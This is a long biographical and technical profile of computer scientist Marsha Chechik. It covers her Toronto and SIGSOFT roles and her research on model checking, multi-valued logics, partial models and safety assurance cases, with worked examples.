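# Marsha Chechik: career and research in formal methods and software engineering

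## Who is Marsha Chechik, and what posts has she held?

Marsha Chechik is a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, where she holds the Bell University Labs Chair in Software Engineering. She works on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying software and checking that it meets its specification. Since 2024 she has also chaired SIGSOFT, the special interest group on software engineering of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

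### Formal methods and model checking

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do or must never do. For example, a lift's door must never be open while the car moves. Testers can ride the lift a thousand times without trouble and may still miss a sequence of button presses that sets it moving with the door open. To rule that out, engineers need a description of the lift that a computer can search completely.

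Such a description is a model. For this lift it can consist of three facts: the door is open or closed, the car is moving or still, and a call is waiting or not. Each combination is a state, so there are eight. A few rules for passing from one state to the next turn the model into a state machine:

- A passenger who presses a button sets a call waiting.
- If a call is waiting and the car is still, the car starts.
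- When a moving car arrives, it stops, the call clears and the door opens.
- An open door can close.

The requirement on the door is a temporal property, a statement about the system's behaviour over time, which engineers write in a temporal logic. In Computation Tree Logic (CTL), which Chechik used in her doctoral work, the requirement is written AG ¬(open ∧ moving). *Analyzing Safety Properties of Requirements* (Atlee, Chechik and Gannon, 1997) defines AG f as true in a state if f holds in every state along every path that starts there. The weaker formula EF f is true in a state if some path from it leads to a state where f holds.

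Model checking automatically explores all the states a model can reach to decide whether a property holds. The lift begins with its door closed, the car still and no call. A passenger presses a button, the car starts, the car arrives and opens its door, someone presses again before the door closes, and the car starts. After these five steps the lift is moving with its door open. A model checker returns this path as a counterexample, which shows the designer that the second rule doesn't require the door to be closed. Once the designer adds "and the door is closed" to that rule, the lift can reach only five of its eight states, and none of them breaks the property. This proves that the property holds for the model, but the proof covers the real lift only as far as the model is faithful to it.

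The main obstacle is size. Thirty yes-or-no facts give more than a billion combinations, and ordinary programs have far more than thirty. The practical skill is in removing detail without hiding the errors.

### The doctorate at Maryland

Chechik received her doctorate from the University of Maryland in 1996. Her adviser was John Dennis Gannon, according to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Maria Marsha A. Chechik*. Her thesis, *Automatic Analysis of Consistency between Requirements and Designs*, started from a gap in the formal methods of the time. Analysts could already show that a set of requirements was safe, but this did not establish whether the design and program met those requirements. Human reviewers were good at spotting local mistakes but could not keep track of every state a large program might be in at a given line.

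The requirements were written in SCR, a notation named after the Software Cost Reduction project at the US Naval Research Laboratory. SCR describes a system as a set of modes, with a table of the events that move it from one mode to another. For example, one row in the table for a small pump controller moves the system from Off to Operating when the switch turns on while the pump is working. In *Automatic Analysis of Consistency between Implementations and Requirements*, a forerunner of the thesis, Chechik and Gannon (1995) called a program consistent with such tables if it makes exactly the transitions they list and satisfies the safety properties the user has stated.

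Their tool, Analyzer, worked on a C program to which the programmer had added short comments wherever the code changed or tested something the requirements mention. They needed roughly one comment for every ten lines. Analyzer followed the program's possible routes and worked out, for each commented point, the set of values each variable might have there. It then threw away everything except the changes of state, which left a small state machine, and checked this machine against two kinds of property that it had generated from the tables:

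- *Only legal transitions.* If the pump controller is in its Error mode, then one step earlier it was either already in Error, or in Off or Operating with the pump just failing.
- *All legal transitions.* Somewhere in the program there is a step from Off to Error at which the pump has just failed.

Atlee and colleagues explain that the first check should catch every illegal transition but will also produce some false reports, and that the second may overlook some missing transitions but reports only those that really are missing.

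The test case was a monitoring system that watches the water level in a container and shuts off a pump when the level leaves its limits. Before looking at any code, Atlee and colleagues ran a model checker on the requirements and found counterexamples to all four of the properties they had expected to hold. In one serious case, the operator was holding down the self-test button when the water went out of range, and the system delayed shutting down because it was due to enter test mode. If the operator let go within half a second, the test never began, but the event that should have triggered the shutdown had already passed, so the system kept operating with the water outside its limits.

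The program also had errors. It was about 1,300 lines of FORTRAN and assembler, which Chechik and Gannon translated into C, and only eight of its 54 functions needed comments. Analyzer reported 34 violations for illegal mode changes, all at five places in the code, and ten required mode changes that the program never made. Chechik and Gannon traced these to three causes: the code tested the wrong water-level variable, never calculated how long the operator had held a button, and could not enter the mode for complete failure.

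All four safety properties passed on this same program, but the authors acknowledged that this meant little. The program never set the variable for a long button press to true, so most of the formulas held trivially. Checking only the safety properties would have missed this omission. Comparing transitions exposed it, which is a good argument for the thesis's stricter notion of consistency.

Analyzer relied on the comments, so a correct comment beside incorrect code could hide a mistake. False reports were also common. When Atlee and colleagues repeated the exercise on a 300-line design of the monitor, 15 messages about mode changes came down to eight actual invalid transitions, and 37 messages about the system's outputs came down to 12. Chechik accepted this imprecision deliberately. *Automatic Analysis of Consistency between Requirements and Designs*, a journal article that kept the thesis's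 title, justifies the tool, by then named CORD, on the grounds that its running time grows as a low-degree polynomial, while more exact methods face exponential growth in the number of states.

### Toronto

Chechik joined Toronto's computer science department in 1996 as an assistant professor, later received tenure, and has held a cross-appointment in electrical and computer engineering since 2000. Her profile on the conference-hosting service Researchr lists visiting posts at Lucent Technologies and Imperial College London in 2002–03 and at Stony Brook University in 2013. During these years, her research moved on to multi-valued logics, which have truth values beyond true and false, and to partial models, which leave some design decisions open. She later worked on assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

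Chechik was the first woman to chair the University of Toronto's Department of Computer Science. Sources conflict on when her term began. *Candidate for Chair*, the biography and statement she wrote for the 2024 SIGSOFT election, gives 2018–22, while the department and her own University of Toronto page, *About me*, give 2019–22. The later start is almost certainly right, because the university's announcement at the time, *Marsha Chechik starts two-year term as Chair of Department of Computer Science*, lists her as interim chair for the academic year 2019–20 and then as chair for two years from 1 July 2020.

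She went directly from that post to serving as acting dean. The University of Toronto's *Professor Marsha Chechik named acting Dean for Faculty of Information* (2022) gives the term as six months from 1 July 2022, while the dean, Wendy Duff, was on administrative leave. Chechik's election biography also gives 2022 as the start of her Bell chair.

### Conferences and journals

Chechik has co-chaired ten conference programme committees. Computer scientists publish much of their main work at conferences, so the people who run these committees strongly influence what the field reads.

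| Year | Conference | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | CONCUR | Theory of concurrent systems |
| 2008 | CASCON | Computer science and software engineering |
| 2009 | FASE | Fundamental approaches to software engineering |
| 2014 | ASE | Automated software engineering |
| 2016 | TACAS | Tools for constructing and analysing systems |
| 2016 | VSTTE | Verified software |
| 2018 | ICSE | Software engineering in general |
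| 2021 | ESEC/FSE | Software engineering in general |
| 2023 | FM | Formal methods |
| 2024 | MODELS | Modelling of software and systems |

The list covers two communities that do not always interact, logicians who prove properties of programs and engineers who study how people build them. It also includes the three large general software engineering conferences, ICSE, FSE and ASE.

Chechik was an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2003–07 and 2010–13, and became its associate editor-in-chief in 2023. She is also on the editor team of *Software and Systems Modeling*. In that journal's annual editorial, *Report on the state and changes of the SoSyM journal (2025 summary)*, Challita, Chechik and colleagues (2026) report 466 submissions in 2025, an acceptance rate of about 24 per cent, and an average of 114 days from submission to final decision, down from 162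 in 2022.

### SIGSOFT and the 2024 election

Chechik was vice-chair of SIGSOFT from 2021 to 2024. SIGSOFT sponsors or co-sponsors more than 20 conferences, gives awards and pays for students to travel. Her job included approving the conferences' budgets and timetables. One result she cites is a summer-school programme that paid for students around the world to learn from leading researchers. In 2022 she was also one of the first seven members of CARES, the SIGSOFT committee that helps people who experience or witness harassment or discrimination at its events.

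She stood for chair of SIGSOFT in 2024 against Cristian Cadar of Imperial College London. Chechik promised to try to raise membership, to "better understand, rationalize, and unify" the way conferences and journals work, to make the community more accessible to underrepresented groups, to support junior researchers and to reduce reviewers' workload. Cadar put ACM's move to open access first, under which authors or their institutions pay to publish and readers pay nothing. Chechik mentioned that change only in a parenthesis, as part of her plans for conferences and journals. She won a term that runs to 2027. ACM's SIGSOFT roster lists Massimiliano Di Penta as her vice-chair, with Kelly Blincoe, Claire Le Goues, David Lo and Emerson Murphy-Hill as members at large.

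These six and Thomas Zimmermann set out SIGSOFT's position in a joint paper for ICSE in April 2026. Di Penta, Blincoe and colleagues (2026), in *Future of Software Engineering Research*, sorted the free-text answers to a community survey that Margaret Storey and André van der Hoek had prepared for a workshop at the conference. Of the 47 relevant answers on what works, eleven praised the community's openness, ten its welcoming conferences and eight its respect for people. Of the 42 on what does not work, nine mentioned the cost of attending, eight the format of conferences and five the absence of certain countries and populations. When the survey asked for one change, 37 answers concerned the way the field publishes and 21 concerned inclusion. These numbers are small, and the respondents who wanted a new publication model did not agree on which one.

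Some of the resentment was about money. Three respondents complained of the constraints that ACM and its sister society, the IEEE, place on organisers, and saw the societies' overhead as a kind of profit. Di Penta and colleagues replied that for each $100 a conference spends, about $14 goes to ACM for staff, offices and services such as insurance, submission systems and plagiarism checks. About $6, along with any surplus, goes to SIGSOFT, which spends it on travel grants, awards and shared software. SIGSOFT also uses this money to cover the losses of conferences that fail to break even, which has happened often in the past several years. The figures do not include totals or show whether the combined $20 is a fair price, but SIGSOFT has promised to publish its own budget on its website.

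The proposed changes are mostly experiments and options. At the 2025 VL/HCC conference, organisers tried two ways for an absent researcher to present a poster: a video call on a large television, and a virtual-reality headset in which visitors met the presenter's avatar. The television was familiar and gave good sound and picture. The headset shut out the noise of the hall but was harder to set up, and both needed someone on the spot to encourage visitors to stop. The leadership also wants to continue its programme for African researchers and copy it elsewhere, "money permitting". It lists three options for the conference system as a whole, without choosing between them: holding more conferences side by side, having a single committee review papers and assign them to a later conference, or moving publication to journals altogether. The last passage discusses the place of software-engineering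 research in the era of generative AI.

Progress has been uneven compared with the election statement. Inclusion has pilot schemes and a budget line, but the plan to unify conferences and journals is so far only a list. There is little evidence about reviewers' workload because the seven authors left answers about the reviewing process out of their analysis, though a single reviewing committee might well reduce it. They give no membership figures.

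Chechik asked SIGSOFT's members for their views again at its fiftieth anniversary celebration, held in Montreal in July 2026 during that year's FSE conference. One session covered the past and another the future. Her slides for the day, *SIGSOFT50* (Chechik, 2026), list "a community-generated agenda" for the next 50 years as one of the event's aims. She moderated a panel of four researchers, and the questions included what they would change about how the field evaluates research. Participants then wrote the biggest risks and opportunities on sticky notes, voted with dots and worked in groups on proposals, which the organisers promised to photograph, transcribe and synthesise.

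SIGSOFT also launched its Software Engineering Academy at the event, with 80 founding members drawn from ACM Fellows in the field and past winners of SIGSOFT's research award. Chechik is an ACM Fellow but is not among the founding members. Gannon, her doctoral adviser, was one of the colleagues remembered at the meeting. He had sat on SIGSOFT's executive committee in 1981–83 and died in 1999.

### Honours

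ACM made Chechik a Distinguished Member in 2018. She became a Fellow of Automated Software Engineering in 2021 and received an Amazon Research Award in 2022. In January 2025 ACM named her among its 2024 Fellows, "for contributions to formal reasoning for quality software development at scale". ACM gives the rank to the top one per cent of its members, and 11 others in her department had received it since the programme began in 1994 (University of Toronto, 2025). By January 2025 she had written more than 200 papers.

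## How can software models be checked when information is missing or contradictory?

An ordinary model checker requires every fact in a model to be either true or false. The lift described earlier meets this condition, but early descriptions of real systems often don't. Engineers may not yet know whether a door sensor can fail, or two engineers may describe the same lift differently.

When a fact is missing from a model, the usual remedy is to copy the state, with the fact true in one copy and false in the other, so three unknown yes-or-no facts turn one state into eight. A contradiction is a worse problem, because classical logic allows anything to be proved from it. Suppose a lift's door closes by itself in one description but not in another. From the first description, it follows that "the door closes by itself or the lift is safe". The second rules out the first half of that sentence,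 so the lift must be safe. The same two steps also prove that the lift is unsafe.

Engineers can discard information until the contradiction goes away, at the risk of discarding the wrong piece, or they can use a logic that allows truth values besides true and false. Chechik, Easterbrook and Petrovykh (2001) took the second approach in *Model-Checking Over Multi-Valued Logics*. Steve Easterbrook was Chechik's colleague in Toronto's computer science department, and the method was part of a joint project on reasoning over inconsistent descriptions of a system.

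### A logic with "maybe"

The simplest of their logics has three truth values, which from least to most true are false (F), maybe (M) and true (T). This order is a lattice, which means that any two values have a meet, the highest value that is no truer than either, and a join, the lowest value that is at least as true as both. "And" is the meet and "or" is the join, so "T and M" is M, and "F or M" is also M. Negation reverses the order, swapping T and F and leaving M unchanged.

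Most of the familiar laws still hold, including double negation. But "p and not p" is no longer always false, because "M and not M" is M, so a contradiction no longer proves everything. The method works for any finite lattice whose "and" and "or" distribute over each other and whose negation behaves this way, and the user chooses which lattice to supply.

Transitions between states can also be "maybe". This changes the basic step of model checking, which is to decide whether some next state satisfies a property p (in CTL, EX p). For a state s, the rule is:

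EX p at s = the join, over all successors t, of (value of the transition from s to t) meet (value of p at t)

Suppose s has two successors. A "maybe" (M) transition leads to a state where p is true (T), and a "true" transition leads to one where p is false (F). The first successor contributes "M and T", which is M, and the second contributes "T and F", which is F. The join of these two values is M. A third successor where p is true, reached by a "true" transition, would raise the result to T regardless of the other two.

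### The thermostat

Chechik and her co-authors illustrated the method with two small models of a thermostat. In the heater model, the system starts in OFF and moves to IDLE1 when someone switches it on. It waits there for a temperature reading, then goes to HEAT if the room is too cold or to IDLE2 if it isn't. The air-conditioner model has a state AC in place of HEAT. It also allows for a broken sensor by returning to IDLE1 if the reading fails in AC or IDLE2.

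To merge the models, Chechik and colleagues kept T or F where the two agreed and wrote M nearly everywhere else. The transition from IDLE2 to IDLE1, for example, exists only in the air-conditioner model, so it becomes M. They also used common sense about temperature: a room that is too hot is not too cold. They then asked five questions:

| Question | Heater | Air conditioner | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
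| Can the system go to IDLE1 from everywhere? | F | T | F |
| Can the heater come on when the temperature falls below the desired level? | T | – | T |
| Can the system be turned off in every computation? | F | F | F |
| Is heat on only if air conditioning is off? | – | – | F |
| Can heat be on when the temperature is above the desired level? | – | – | M |

A dash means the model lacks the information to answer. The two models give different answers to the first question, but the merged answer is F rather than M because the merged machine has no transition from HEAT to IDLE1. The third answer is F throughout because every state has a transition to itself, so the system may run for ever. The last answer is M because the air-conditioner model has no information about the heater, which leaves "heat is on" at M in the state AC.

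The fourth question's answer is listed as F, but the rules above give M for "heat is on only if air conditioning is off", because the air conditioner has the value M in the merged model's HEAT state. F fits the stronger statement that heat is on exactly when air conditioning is off, which fails in OFF because neither runs there.

Properties about longer paths repeat the same basic step until the values settle. Take the property that heat can come on by a path along which the room is never too cold beforehand:

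1. At the start, each state gets its value for "heat is on": T in HEAT, M in AC and F in the other three.
2. IDLE2 has a certain transition to HEAT and the room there is not too cold, so it rises to T. IDLE1 has one too, but the temperature there is still unknown, so it rises only to M.
3. AC rises to T through IDLE2, and OFF rises to M through IDLE1.
4. Another round changes nothing.

The system starts in OFF, so the answer is M. The doubt comes from the two states in which the thermostat has not yet read the temperature.

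### The price of extra truth values

XChek, a tool written in Java, carries out this procedure. The user supplies a model, a lattice and a property, and XChek returns one of the lattice's values, with a counterexample where one applies. According to the 2001 analysis, the procedure always terminates. A state's value can rise at most as many times as the lattice has levels, which limits the number of rounds, but in the worst case the total time still grows with the cube of the number of states and exponentially with the number of truth values. Chechik and her co-authors expected typical runs to be much faster and left case studies for later.

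Chechik, Devereux and colleagues acknowledged in *Efficient Multiple-Valued Model-Checking Using Lattice Representations* that a finite number of truth values adds no expressive power, but said that it often gives a much smaller state space. A few additional yes-or-no facts could carry the same information. Richer lattices also preserve distinctions that a plain "maybe" would lose. In the paper's example, pedants hold that the second millennium began in 1001, so it includes the year 2000 but not 1000, while people who wanted an early party hold the reverse. With a pair of values for each year, one for each group, 2000 gets "true, false" and 1000 gets "false, true", so each group's view is kept.

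They also found a more efficient way to compute. Every value in a lattice is a join of basic values, which are not joins of any others, much as whole numbers are products of primes. A lattice for two parties who may each answer T, M or F has nine values, but only four are basic. The tool can store one ordinary set of states for each basic value. "And" and "or" then take a number of set operations proportional to the number of basic values, while the earlier encoding could need as many operations as the square of the number of all values.

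Glenn Bruns and Patrice Godefroid of Bell Laboratories extended this idea in *Model Checking with Multi-Valued Logics* by treating each building block as an "expert" who counts that value and everything above it as true. With three values there is a pessimist, who accepts only T, and an optimist, who accepts M as well. If an ordinary model checker finds that the property holds for both, the answer is T; if only for the optimist, M; if for neither, F. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of experts. Engineers can get the same answers from checkers they already have, which makes the logic easier to use but weakens the case for special-purpose tools. Bruns and Godefroid saw one advantage in the direct approach, which can do more of its work on demand.

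XChek remained a research tool. The University of Toronto's *xchek user manual* describes it as a "best-effort" implementation, recommends restarting it before loading a new model, and warns that it sometimes runs out of memory while computing a counterexample.

### Separating real choices from lost information

Information can also be missing because a tool has discarded it. Software model checkers such as Microsoft's SLAM replace a program's variables with a few yes-or-no predicates, such as "x = 2", to keep the number of states manageable. When the predicates don't determine whether a condition in the code is true, the tool explores both branches. If it finds a path to an error, it checks whether the real program could follow that path. If not, it adds a predicate and starts again.

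Gurfinkel and Chechik (2006), in *Why Waste a Perfectly Good Abstraction?*, argued that this "free choice" mixes real choices with information lost in the abstraction. Whether a file opens is a real choice because it depends on the world outside the program, but the program may completely determine whether x is greater than 0 even when the abstraction leaves it open. Their tool, YASM, distinguishes the two cases with a four-valued logic devised by the philosopher Nuel Belnap.

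A step in the abstract program is true if the real program can certainly take it, false if it cannot, and unknown if the abstraction has lost the information needed to decide. The fourth value marks a step that certainly happens but ends in a less precise state. Suppose the tool tracks only whether y ≤ 2, which is currently false, and the program subtracts 1 from y. The predicate becomes true if y was 3 but stays false if y was 10, so the steps to "y ≤ 2" and "y > 2" are both unknown. The step to a state in which the predicate has no value gets the fourth value, because the program certainly ends up there.

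One of their examples is a program that sets x to 0, tests whether x > 0, adds or subtracts 1 accordingly, and then reaches line P1 either way. An older kind of tool has to add the predicate x > 0 to confirm this. The rule for "some next state" doesn't help by itself, because each branch contributes "unknown and true", and the join of two unknowns is unknown. Gurfinkel and Chechik added a second test: if every possible successor definitely has the property, then some successor does, because the program always has a next state. With this test, YASM gets the answer without the predicate. It can also skip awkward arithmetic, such as square roots inside a condition, when both branches lead to the same line.

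YASM proves a property, disproves it, or finds that the answer depends on what the abstraction left out. In the last case, it produces a path with an unknown step, which indicates the predicate to add next. The extra truth values add little overhead because Gurfinkel and Chechik encoded each four-valued function as a pair of ordinary two-valued functions, which requires one additional yes-or-no variable.

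Gurfinkel and Chechik tried YASM on five C programs of 2,240 to 6,885 lines, adapted from examples distributed with another checker, BLAST. Four of the programs had no reachable error. YASM was roughly three to six times faster than BLAST on three of these (15.4 seconds against 52 on the largest) and slower on the other (2.5 seconds against 1). It found the error in the fifth program in 5.7 seconds. They gave no BLAST time for that program because the real program often cannot follow the error paths BLAST reports. They used BLAST only as a baseline, since the two tools work very differently, and five programs are too few for a ranking. But the tests do show that using four truth values did not make the tool too slow to use. Support for recursive functions was still future work. In a talk at Microsoft around the same time, Gurfinkel said the prototype could handle programs of up to a few thousand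 lines and had worked on device drivers and on parts of OpenSSH and a Linux filesystem.

### Designs with open decisions

YASM is meant to remove each "maybe". In early design, though, a "maybe" can be worth keeping because the engineers haven't decided yet and don't want to guess. *Partial Models* (Famelis, Salay and Chechik, 2012) defines this kind of uncertainty as having several possible models and not yet knowing which one is right.

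A partial model is a diagram in which each element is marked True (must be present), False (must be absent) or Maybe, together with a "may formula" that specifies which combinations of Maybe elements are allowed. It represents the set of complete models that fit both the markings and the formula. The approach works for any graph-based modelling language, such as class diagrams or state machines.

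Their example is a file-sharing program that can be idle, downloading or sharing. The team has two open decisions. The first is what happens when a download ends:

- a "benevolent" program starts sharing the file,
- a "selfish" one goes idle,
- a "compromise" lets the peers already connected finish and then goes idle.

The second is whether users may restart a finished download. B, S and C stand for the three behaviours, and R stands for the restart option. The may formula amounts to "exactly one of B, S and C is true", and R can be true or false. This allows 3 × 2 = 6 of the 16 possible combinations.

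To check a property, the tool translates the partial model and the property into logical formulas. It then uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to check whether any allowed design has the property and whether any lacks it. The result is True if all allowed designs have the property, False if none do, and Maybe if only some do. This is more precise than combining truth values step by step. For example, "p or not p" holds whether p turns out to be true or false, so the SAT method gives True, but the three-valued logic above gives M whenever p is M.

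The team's code generator requires that no two transitions share both a starting state and an end state. The selfish designs break this rule because "cancel" and "completed" both lead from downloading to idle. The other four of the six designs pass, so the answer is Maybe, and the solver supplies an example that passes and one that fails. The team can then refine the partial model by adding the property to the may formula, which leaves the four designs that pass. If the team also requires that users can cancel any operation, the two compromise designs are ruled out too. The program must then be benevolent, and only the restart question is still open. Any property that was True for all six designs, or False for all six, stays that way after refinement.

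Famelis and colleagues measured the speed of working with partial models on randomly generated models with 30, 240, 930 or 2,550 elements, each standing for 5, 50, 100 or 200 designs. They compared this with the conventional approach of handling each design as a separate model. For checking a property and finding an example, the partial model was about 2.5 times faster with 5 designs and between 20 and 30 times faster with 50 or more. Refinement, however, was at least 20 times slower with the partial model when there were 5 designs. It was clearly faster only with 200 designs and models below the largest size, by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. They therefore recommend keeping the designs as a list when there are only a few.

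The researchers acknowledged that random formulas are a weak guide to real work, so they added a case from UMLet, an open-source diagram editor. Items pasted in UMLet did not appear on top of the others. The researchers drew a fix in the design model, but it broke two consistency rules, and the possible repairs combined into 220 alternatives. A check that pasting still creates a new item returned True for all of them, about 31 times faster than the conventional approach. A check that the pasted item lands on top returned Maybe. The researchers collected the failing alternatives into a separate partial model and found that all of them lacked the operation that moves an item to the top. This step took about five times as long as the conventional approach, and refinement took 20 times as long.

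The UMLet case is the best evidence that a "maybe" answer can help an engineer, because the answer led to a cause and a smaller set of repairs. The researchers ran the case themselves, however, so there is still little evidence on whether working engineers would use the method. Michalis Famelis's doctoral thesis, *Managing Design-Time Uncertainty in Software Models*, describes a pilot user study in which people asked to express uncertainty tended to write it into the diagram itself, close to the existing notation. The study supports the choice of notation but doesn't test the method's benefits.

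Engineers also could not run a partial model, only analyse it. Bagherzadeh, Kahani and colleagues at two other Canadian universities built an engine that runs partial state machines, described in *Execution of Partial State Machine Models* (2021). It inserts decision points where information is missing and takes the missing choices from the user or a script.

### The three co-authors

Arie Gurfinkel and Famelis were doctoral students at Toronto when they did this work with Chechik. The alumni list of the University of Toronto PLSE Group dates their doctorates to 2007 and 2016. Gurfinkel went on to the Software Engineering Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, and is now a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Waterloo. Famelis is an associate professor at the Université de Montréal. He kept working with Chechik after moving there, including on *Software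 Product Lines with Design Choices* (Famelis, Rubin and colleagues, 2017), which applied the idea of open decisions to families of related products.

Rick Salay seems to have been Chechik's collaborator rather than her student. He spent 15 years in industry, finishing as chief architect at InSystems Technologies, before earning a doctorate at Toronto in 2011 with the thesis *Using Modeler Intent in Software Engineering*. During his doctoral years he wrote a 2008 paper with John Mylopoulos and Easterbrook. By 2012 he was a research associate at both Toronto and Waterloo, and he now holds that position at Waterloo, in a laboratory that works on automated driving.

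## How did her work move from managing models to arguing that systems are safe?

Engineers describe a car or a medical device using many models, which different people maintain. One diagram shows the parts, another shows the messages they exchange, and other documents record tests and possible failures. They all describe the same product, so a change to one can make others wrong. Chechik's group developed tools for keeping these models and documents consistent. The argument that the product is safe depends on all of them, and the group later applied its tools to that argument too.

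In *Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems*, Kokaly, Salay and colleagues (2017) explained their method with the small example of a car's power sliding door, taken from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. A door controller receives the driver's request, uses the speed supplied by a separate unit to check that the car is going no faster than 15 km/h, and powers the motor that moves the door. As a second safeguard, a redundant switch cuts the motor's power above 15 km/h, whatever the controller does. If an engineer deletes this switch from the diagram of parts, every other diagram that refers to it is out of date.

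### Operations on whole models

Model management provides operations that take whole models as their inputs, much as arithmetic takes numbers. There are four basic ones:

- *Relate* records which elements of two models correspond, such as a part in one diagram and the sender of a message in another.
- *Merge* combines related models into one, as Chechik and Easterbrook did with the two thermostats.
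- *Slice* starts from a chosen element and collects everything that depends on it.
- *Transform* produces a new model from an old one by fixed rules.

The group's graphical tool for this work, MMINT, displays a collection of models as a "megamodel", a diagram in which each box is a whole model and each line is a relationship between two models. Alessio Di Sandro led its development, according to Kokaly's *Managing Assurance Cases in Model Based Software Systems* (2019). Engineers can apply an operation to every model in the collection, combine the results, or select the models that meet a condition.

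Manufacturers also sell product lines, which are families of products that share most of their parts and differ in optional features. Twenty optional features allow up to 2²⁰ variants, or more than a million, so nobody can run an operation on each one. The alternative is to keep a single model of the whole family, in which each element has a label stating which features it requires, and to "lift" the operation so that it runs once on the labelled model. If M is the labelled model, c is a choice of features and M|c is the product that results, then F is a correct lifting of an operation f when, for every permitted c:

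F(M)|c = f(M|c)

Running the lifted operation and then choosing a product gives the same result as choosing the product first. Suppose the redundant switch is optional and an engineer slices the model to find what depends on the speed unit. The lifted slice always includes the door controller and the motor, and it includes the redundant switch with the label "only if the customer orders it". One run covers cars with and without the switch, although the tool has to analyze the labels as well as the parts. The labels work much like the may formula of a partial model, except that the company intends to build many of the variants, while only one of a partial model's designs will turn out to be right.

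### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe, secure or reliable in a given setting. For the lift described earlier, its main parts could be:

- *Claim:* the door is never open while the car moves.
- *Strategy:* the reasoning step that breaks this claim into smaller ones, here an argument from model checking. It needs four subclaims: the model represents the lift faithfully, the formula expresses the requirement correctly, the model checker found no violation, and the checking procedure is itself sound.
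- *Evidence:* the model checker's report, which supports the third subclaim.
- *Context:* information a reader needs to interpret the argument, such as the formula AG ¬(open ∧ moving).

The four subclaims follow a model-checking example in *PLACIDUS* (2024), which is about assurance cases for product lines. Engineers usually draw such arguments as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

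Real safety cases are much larger. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. After a design change, someone has to work out which parts of the case are still valid.

### Reusing the argument after a design change

In 2016 Kokaly, Salay and colleagues proposed treating the assurance case as another model in the collection. The operations that trace a change from one diagram to the next can then trace it into the argument as well. The method, in the form they published a year later, has five steps:

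1. List the elements that the engineers have added, deleted or modified.
2. Slice the old and new system models to find everything that the change might affect.
3. Follow the links from these elements into the assurance case. Parts that refer directly to something deleted or modified get the mark "revise", because their wording may be wrong. Other affected parts get the mark "recheck", because they may no longer be true.
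4. Spread the marks through the argument. If a subclaim needs rechecking, so does the claim it supports, and so on up the tree.
5. Mark everything else "reuse".

For example, renaming the function that opens the door means revising any claim that contains the old name. Changing how the door opens doesn't change the wording of those claims, but someone must check that they still hold.

Kokaly and her co-authors applied the method to a sliding door that loses its redundant switch. Six claims support the top safety goal. Four of them mention the switch, so the engineers must revise these claims and the four pieces of evidence behind them. The fifth claim is about the door controller, which is connected to the switch in the diagram of parts, so the engineers must recheck that claim. The change doesn't affect the sixth, so they can keep it. In total, eight elements need revision and four need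 rechecking.

The fifth claim shows why rechecking matters. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the most demanding. The engineers had split a level C requirement into level B for the controller and level A for the switch, which they could do because the two safeguards were independent. Without the switch, the controller has to meet level C alone. The wording of the claim about the controller can stay the same, but its evidence is now too weak because level C requires an additional test that compares the code's behaviour with the model's. The basic method does not account for these levels, but one of six refinements in the 2017 work does.

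The refinements are needed because the basic method is deliberately cautious and can flag elements that are fine. Kokaly and colleagues state that it misses no affected element, provided the links between the models and the argument are complete. One refinement takes the kind of change into account. Suppose one claim is that the car warns the driver if the door is open above 15 km/h, and the designers add "stuck" to the door's possible states. The claim is unaffected. It would need revision if it were worded "not closed" instead of "open", because a stuck door is not closed.

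Another refinement links individual names in a claim to the system, so that engineers revise only the name that has changed. This is the only one for which Kokaly and colleagues calculated a saving. They assumed that a recheck costs 1 unit and a revision 2, and counted each claim as 1 plus the number of names to revise. The four claims contain 3, 3, 6 and 2 names, and the four pieces of evidence count as 1 each:

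- Basic method: 2 × (4 + 4 + 7 + 3 + 4) + 4 = 48 units
- With linked names: 2 × (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 4) + 4 = 28 units

This is a demonstration on a textbook example with assumed costs, and nobody measured how long the work takes real engineers. Kokaly later added a larger case study in her thesis, on a lane management system, covering a direct change, an indirect change and a comparison of possible designs. She used MMINT-A, an extension of MMINT for assurance cases, whose development Nick Fung led. The 2017 method also had a more basic gap. It could show how a new component affects existing claims but not whether new claims are needed, and a new component may well introduce a hazard that no existing claim covers.

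Kokaly was a doctoral student at McMaster University, where she had also taken her earlier degrees in software engineering. Chechik and Tom Maibaum of McMaster jointly supervised Kokaly's thesis, which she completed in April 2019. She had begun the doctorate part-time while working as a research engineer, and in September 2016 she took a part-time position at General Motors, which also helped fund the research.

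### How formal should the argument be?

Tracing a change through an argument is useful only if the argument was already sound. *PLACIDUS* calls an assurance case deductive if every strategy is sound, meaning that the parent claim must be true whenever all its subclaims are. Most cases are not deductive because engineers write them in ordinary language and can easily leave out a subclaim.

Chechik, Torin Viger and their co-authors illustrated the problem with two versions of a safety argument for a lane management system. In the first, the reason given for the system's safety is that each of its subsystems is safe. This relies on the unstated assumptions that the list of subsystems is complete and that safe subsystems always make a safe system. Lower down, the only support for the claim that every hazard is covered is that nobody has found any others, and the argument includes no description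 of a search.

The second version argues from hazards. Let H1 and H2 mean that the engineers have dealt with each of two hazards, C that no other hazard is serious enough to matter, and S that the system is safe. The step is then:

C ⇒ ((H1 ∧ H2) ⇒ S)

A machine can check that S follows from C, H1 and H2, but it cannot establish C, which depends on how thoroughly people have looked for hazards.

The group took several common kinds of strategy used in assurance cases, proved the conditions under which each is valid, and turned them into templates. It does not recommend writing whole assurance cases in formal logic, because they would be too hard to create and read. The domain decomposition template, for example, applies to a claim that some property holds for every member of a set D, such as every hazard. An engineer may divide D into smaller sets D₁ to Dₙ and argue for each separately, provided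 that every member of D is in at least one of them (D ⊆ D₁ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ). The group later used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to validate such steps. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, Murphy and colleagues (2025) combine formal templates with the earlier work on product lines and design changes.

A well-formed argument can still rest on weak evidence. If the tests behind H1 were poor, the car may still leave its lane even though the formula above is valid. Formal notation could also make the case look more trustworthy than it is. Chechik and her co-authors accept that doubt about the evidence remains, but argue that a rigorous structure at least shows where that doubt lies.

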